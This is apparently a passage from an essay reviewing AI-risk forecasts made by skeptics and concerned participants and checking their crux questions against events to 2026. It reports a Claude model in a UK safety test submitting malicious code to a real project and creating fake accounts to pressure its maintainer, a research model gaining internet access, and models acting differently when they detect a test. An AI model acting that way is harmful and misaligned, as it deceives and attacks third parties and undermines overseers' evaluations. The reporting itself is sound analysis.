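| AI changes or heavily influences an election result, intentionally and without human direction | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
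| An international body including the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Rosenberg and colleagues rank these questions by raw value of information. Ranking them by share of the maximum instead would put the METR question second for skeptics, at 0.90%.

According to the study's main results, evidence of the three abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. An appendix gives the raised estimate as 0.25% and doesn't explain the difference. Whichever is right, nine skeptics would become more worried and two wouldn't change their estimates.

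Some individual estimates would change a lot. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, because a yes would mean developers were building AI that was hard to control and increasingly autonomous. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, imagining an AI virus that nobody could detect and that pursued a hidden goal after a single mistake. Kim still thought extinction unlikely, partly because people would have other AI systems to defend them. Neither had found the theoretical case strong enough to justify a high estimate, but both said a real demonstration would change their minds.

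James was less impressed by the question because an evaluator might find only weak versions of the abilities, and AI systems might never use them outside a test. A "yes" answer would also prompt people to work harder on alignment and other safeguards.

Blake assigned a higher probability to a yes than most skeptics did because Blake thought evaluators might pressure a model into behaviour that met the criteria, not because Blake expected AI to escape human control. Blake would have given a much lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that an AI had technically met the criteria.

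Two people can therefore answer the same question while imagining different events. A skeptic may picture a laboratory result that only technically counts as a yes, while a concerned participant pictures an AI resisting a government that is trying to turn it off. If they saw the same event, they might change their estimates by similar amounts. This may explain some of the apparent disagreement between Blake and Yael about what a yes would mean.

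### Reliance on peers

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics' second question also depended on superforecasters' opinions.

Each group gave less weight to the other's experts than to its own. A change of mind among superforecasters scored 0.43% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 1.15% for the median skeptic. A change of mind among alignment researchers scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would have kept their estimates and two would have lowered them. Gus said that if the researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds, and that it would depend on their reasons.

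Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, so their responses need not reflect simple conformity. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and learns that superforecasters have moved to 5% can reasonably infer that something alarming has happened. Someone who considers the other side's reasoning unsound has less reason to infer this, because that side might change its mind for equally unsound reasons.

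Even so, these cruxes are a poor test of whether either side responds to evidence. If every superforecaster waited for the others to become worried, all of them could ignore a warning for years. Concerned researchers could keep each other's estimates high in the same way. The participants didn't say what evidence would change their peers' minds, so we can't tell whether the participants would recognise it on their own.

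The institute might have learned more by asking about an independent source that both groups trusted before they knew its conclusion. The METR question came closer to this than the questions about researchers or superforecasters, but Eve and Blake still had doubts about who would judge.

### Why small changes are partly arithmetic

The skeptics' expected changes are much smaller than the concerned group's, but a consistent person with a very low estimate can't expect a large increase. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a higher chance would by itself bring the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%. For the same reason, they can give at most a 0.5% chance of reaching the concerned group's 20%.

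This limits how often skeptics can expect to change their minds, but not how far surprising evidence would move them. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks there is a 1% chance that evaluators will find the three abilities, and would raise their estimate to 1% if they did. If evaluators did not find them, the estimate would fall to (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%)/0.99, or about 0.09%. The value of information is only 0.00006, about a seventieth of Alice's 0.0045. But it is 1.8% of this person's maximum, close to Alice's 2.1%, so the two crux questions are almost equally useful relative to how much each person has left to learn.

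The concerned participants had more room to change in both directions. Someone at 25% could, without contradiction, expect a 75% chance of falling to zero and a 25% chance of becoming certain of catastrophe. A comparison in percentage points therefore reflects people's starting points more than their open-mindedness.

The institute's alternative calculation keeps the skeptics' estimates of the risk after each answer to the METR question, but uses the concerned group's probabilities for those answers. This raises the median value of information for skeptics about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about how likely these abilities are, skeptics should expect to learn far more from the question than their own forecasts imply.

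Each person's best question gives a similar picture to the group's best question. The median score was 9.5% of the maximum for skeptics and 5.3% for concerned participants. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of up to 37 rough answers tends to favor errors that make a question look useful. But they give no reason to think that the skeptics had fewer beliefs that new evidence could change.

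Even so, in both groups the median participant's best question would resolve less than a tenth of their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term expectations, at least on the questions they tried, do not explain most of the disagreement. Better cruxes may exist, and several answers together might matter more than any one, but the institute didn't ask for estimates based on combinations. Adding the separate values would count some evidence twice, because an AI that can evade deactivation is also more likely to write and release better AI without permission.

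### How reliable the conditional forecasts are

Participants never directly gave their estimates after a no. The institute calculated them, as in Alice's case, from the current estimate, the chance of a yes and the estimate after a yes. This makes the four numbers consistent, but an error in any of the three answers also affects the calculated estimate. If Alice had put the chance of a yes at 33% instead of 28%, her calculated estimate after a no would have been 13% instead of 15.7%, even if she had never considered that case.

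Some participants' forecasts were inconsistent. For example, someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% and the chance of a crux at 5% can't consistently put the risk above 2% if the crux happens. The institute asked participants to correct such answers. It discarded six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they remained inconsistent or the participant declined to revise them. It discarded another seven because they implied that catastrophe would be either impossible or certain if the crux didn't happen. The 13 discarded sets were 2% of the total, but four of them were for the skeptics' top question, which was about superforecasters changing their minds.

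The rankings were also uncertain because each group had only 11 members, and not everyone answered every question. To test how much the rankings depended on who took part, the institute repeatedly drew samples from the participants, in which a person could appear more than once. The 2070 growth question stayed near the top for the concerned group in almost every sample, and the question about alignment researchers did nearly as well. For skeptics, the question about superforecasters beat each of the others in about 75% of samples. The order of most of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions was mainly noise.

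The answers could also change when people had more time. One question was whether AI would cause two "warning shots" by 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second would have to come within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%, up from its starting estimate of 25%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, below the starting estimate.

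Extra time may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the longer version also included clarifications, such as that a fall in a company's market value would not count as damage. Individual answers also varied widely, so the median could easily shift. One concerned participant put the risk at 90% if the answer to the crux question turned out to be yes, and another put it at 6%. Still, a group that reverses its answer after more thought may not be able to predict how it would react to a real disaster.

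The forecasts are also hard to use for choosing policies. The institute asked participants to estimate the risk if a given event happened, and most seem to have considered everything else they could infer from the event. The concerned group's median would be 18% if the US government adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, and 27.8% if it didn't. But governments might adopt such policies because AI had already become frightening, or because they had become better at managing it. The lower estimate therefore doesn't mean that participants thought the policies themselves would reduce the risk by that much.

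## Outcomes so far on the questions due by 2030

By early December 2026, almost half the time between the end of the collaboration and its last 2030 deadline had passed. The table shows the median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023 for ten of the crux questions, and each question's current status. "Arguable" means that something has happened that fits part of the question's wording. "Not met" means not met yet, since all of these questions could still be answered yes.

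| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | Met |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Arguable |
| AI beats a team of ten superforecasters in 2030 | 33% | 19% | Not met |
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and evasion | 25% | 1% | Not met |
| A leading model shows it can deceive experts for a sustained period | 15% | 5% | Arguable |
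| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguable |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 3% | Not met |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Not met |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Not met |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | Not met |

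### Mathematics, code and forecasting

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

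Under the question's rules, an AI counts as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the final decision. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The rules don't require the AI to work alone, so it is hard to see how the panel could answer no.

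This is one of the most famous results in mathematics, but the participants said in advance that such a proof would hardly affect their estimates of the risk. The question's value of information was 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and 23.75% if it didn't, so the proof should have made that group slightly less worried, if anything.

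The coding question would have changed their forecasts little more, at 0.48% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. Both groups expected AI to be able to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, and Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a version with 76,000. But the question was whether AI could do this reliably, and one success with a mathematician's guidance doesn't show that. Lean can also check a proof against an exact statement of the theorem, while programmers rarely have an equally exact statement of what ordinary software should do.

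The forecasting question can't be answered before 2030 because it depends on a contest held that year. An AI and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions, and the AI would have to beat the team's median forecast. Half the questions would be about subjects with a long series of past data, such as the oil price, and half about subjects without one, such as a mayoral race in a small town.

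The closest thing to a trial run is ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, which has a similar mix of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. The institute also lists the old baseline as a weakness, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

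A live contest avoids that problem. In summer 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, and the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A margin that small could easily be luck, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' margin was 20 points. The match resembles the one planned for 2030, except that the professionals faced a team of bots instead of a single system. AI still has more than three years to improve, so both groups' forecasts, 33% and 19%, now look too low. A yes would have little effect, however, at 0.20% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

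These results bear on the theory that superforecasters gave low estimates because they knew too little about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The tournament's benchmark questions showed the same pattern, so superforecasters as a group seem to have been slow to recognise how fast AI was improving.

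But this doesn't explain the collaboration's skeptics very well. They gave AI twice the chance that the concerned group did of solving a famous mathematics problem, and a slightly higher chance of writing reliable code. They were less confident about other abilities, such as assembling a detailed model car, which they gave a 5% chance compared with the concerned group's 20%. Despite expecting this much of AI by 2030, they put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 0.1%. Their reasons must have had more to do with what capable AI would do, or how people would respond to it.

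### What evaluators have found

Participants said they would learn more from evidence of dangerous behaviour. For the METR question to be answered yes, an evaluator has to conclude that AI models can acquire resources, evade deactivation, and make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves, even if they never carry out those plans. The evidence has to come from the real world or a close simulation of it. No evaluator is known to have reached that conclusion.

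METR came closest to addressing this in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, and it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. This doesn't show whether the models have the three abilities, since a model might have all three and still be unable to cause a catastrophe.

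METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In 2023, the institute expected the concerned group to become less worried if years passed without evidence of these abilities, but a lack of evidence is less reassuring if the evaluators think the available methods might miss something.

Yael, in the concerned group, gave a yes a 31.5% chance. If a finding was equally likely at any time before the deadline, the chance of one in the remaining 54% of the period is 1 − 0.685^0.54, or about 18%. Yael estimated the risk at 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no. Weighting these by the new chance suggests that the time that has passed should lower Yael's overall estimate from 22.9% to 21.4%. The drop should be smaller if Yael expected the abilities to appear late in the decade, when AI would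 be more advanced.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

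The incident does not meet the criteria of the METR question, because submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts do not show that a model can plan its own replication or resist being shut down. It comes closer to meeting those of another question, which requires a "significant concrete example" of a leading model seeking power through sustained deception of human experts. A software maintainer is an expert, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But an attempt to deceive someone does not prove that the model could sustain the deception, and the question doesn't define "sustained". A yes would have meant little to either group anyway, at 0.08% of the maximum for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics.

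The shutdown question requires an AI system that cost at least $10 million to show power-seeking behaviour, and its developers to then try to disable or destroy it. Qualifying behaviours include autonomously hacking and autonomously manipulating people into acting on the AI's behalf. Mythos 5's actions plausibly fit, though someone could object that the testers set up the situation and turned off the safeguards. But Anthropic isn't known to have tried to disable or destroy the model in response.

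OpenAI's reaction to a different incident fits the second part better. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This would count as power-seeking under the question if the model had got around its developers' restrictions, but not if it had gained access through someone's mistake. It is also not clear that stopping work on a set of models for 11 days counts as an attempt to disable one of them. Each company's incident fits part of the question, but both parts must be true of the same system for the answer to be yes.

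The pause also falls far short of what another question requires, which is enforced international agreements to stop AI research for at least six months. The concerned group gave that a 5% chance and the skeptics 3%.

Each side can easily fit these incidents into the view it already held. Skeptics expected early misbehaviour to be minor and people to respond by tightening their safeguards. OpenAI did respond, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A concerned participant could reply that a model attacked a stranger's project even though it could explain why doing so was wrong, and that its safety training had not prevented the attack. We would expect these reactions if the two groups start from different assumptions about how well people contain new dangers. However, nobody has asked the 22 participants for new estimates, so we don't know whether the incidents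 changed their minds.

The incidents are modest evidence that worried people aren't only imagining the first steps towards a catastrophe. Deception and unauthorised attacks by AI models have now been documented at least once outside a simulation. But a malicious code submission is a long way from human extinction, and the incidents don't show how likely AI is to cause extinction.

Test results have also become harder to interpret. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often described the situation as a test. Ume, in the concerned group, argued in 2023 that a powerful AI with hostile aims would hide its abilities. The newer models may simply behave better. But if models act differently when they detect a test, good results will persuade people like Ume less than the institute assumed when it wrote its questions.

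### Large-scale damage and required testing

No event reported so far meets the criteria for a "warning shot", an event in which AI kills more than 10,000 people or does more than $10 billion of damage within three days. In the one-hour version, which required two such events of increasing size, the institute clarified that drone attacks in Ukraine would not count as caused by AI, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist attack would count if advanced AI had made a much more dangerous bioweapon possible.

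Some experts think disasters on roughly this scale are fairly likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, asked about 24 kinds of AI risk. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts thought 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This threshold is higher than the institute's, but it has no three-day limit, so losses that accumulated over several years might count.

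The median forecasts differed most on whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group gave this an 80% chance, and the skeptics gave it 10%. No general federal requirement appears to be in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The question doesn't specify which AI systems a rule would have to cover, so a narrow rule might be enough for the question to resolve yes.

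The answer to the regulation question would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group, but it may still be evidence of how the concerned group reasons. If the answer is no, that group will have greatly overestimated what the government would do, whereas people who habitually expect the worst would be more likely to underestimate it. But the concerned participants may have expected regulation because they thought AI would soon become frightening enough to force governments to act, in which case their forecast was not especially optimistic.

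### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts come from a wider range of fields than the tournament's AI specialists did. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

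In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians, together with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September. Here they are beside the tournament's estimates for 2022:

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
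|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's experts gave less than half the tournament experts' estimate of the risk from AI by 2100. This supports the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts. It doesn't mean that experts have become less worried, because the two groups consist largely of different kinds of people. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the panel's experts gave 10%, close to the tournament superforecasters' 9% and half the tournament experts' 20%. A good part of the original gap may therefore have come from who took part, regardless of how they reasoned. But the panel's experts still put the risk from AI at more than twice the superforecasters' 2022 figure, so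 recruitment probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The AI models' median forecast for 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' and nearly matches the tournament experts'. This is a problem for anyone who trusts superforecasters because of their accuracy, since these models belong to the generation that has roughly matched superforecasters on short-run questions. The models may have reached their number by good reasoning, or they may be repeating the published estimates of worried people. They also disagree with each other, and their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

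An AI model's record on short-run questions is no better a guide to its accuracy about 2100 than a person's record is. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. He lists conditional forecasts among these other kinds, and the collaboration relied on them throughout.

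### Whether the peers have changed their minds

The skeptics' most informative question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate of AI extinction to at least 5%. The institute would have to survey the same people again in 2030, and it seems no repeat survey has been published so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asked the panel's superforecasters about an AI-caused catastrophe. Their answers can't settle the question directly, but they can limit how high a consistent estimate of extinction could be, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe. A group whose median for catastrophe is below 5% can't consistently have a median of 5% or more for extinction. By the same reasoning, the panel's experts can't have a median above 5% for extinction by 2100.

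For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of existential catastrophe had halved. There is no public sign that any of them has said so. Paul Christiano sounds more alarmed, if anything. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of people losing control of AI very soon, with disastrous and permanent results. This statement gives no probability, and it concerns the timing of a disaster as well as its likelihood. Christiano could expect the danger to come sooner without thinking it more likely overall. He could also expect people to lose control of AI without dying out, which would not count as an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's definition.

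Nate Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he is unlikely to have halved his estimate. Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah do not appear to have published updated figures. If neither Christiano nor Soares halves his estimate, all three of the others would have to halve theirs for the answer to be yes.

Other alignment researchers have also given high estimates recently. The warning in Chivers's headline came from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The economist Tim Harford quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and suggests that people who can't keep track of so many considerations may be making up a number instead. Hubinger is not one of the five, so his estimate does not affect the question's outcome. But it gives concerned participants no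 reason to think the people they trust are becoming less worried.
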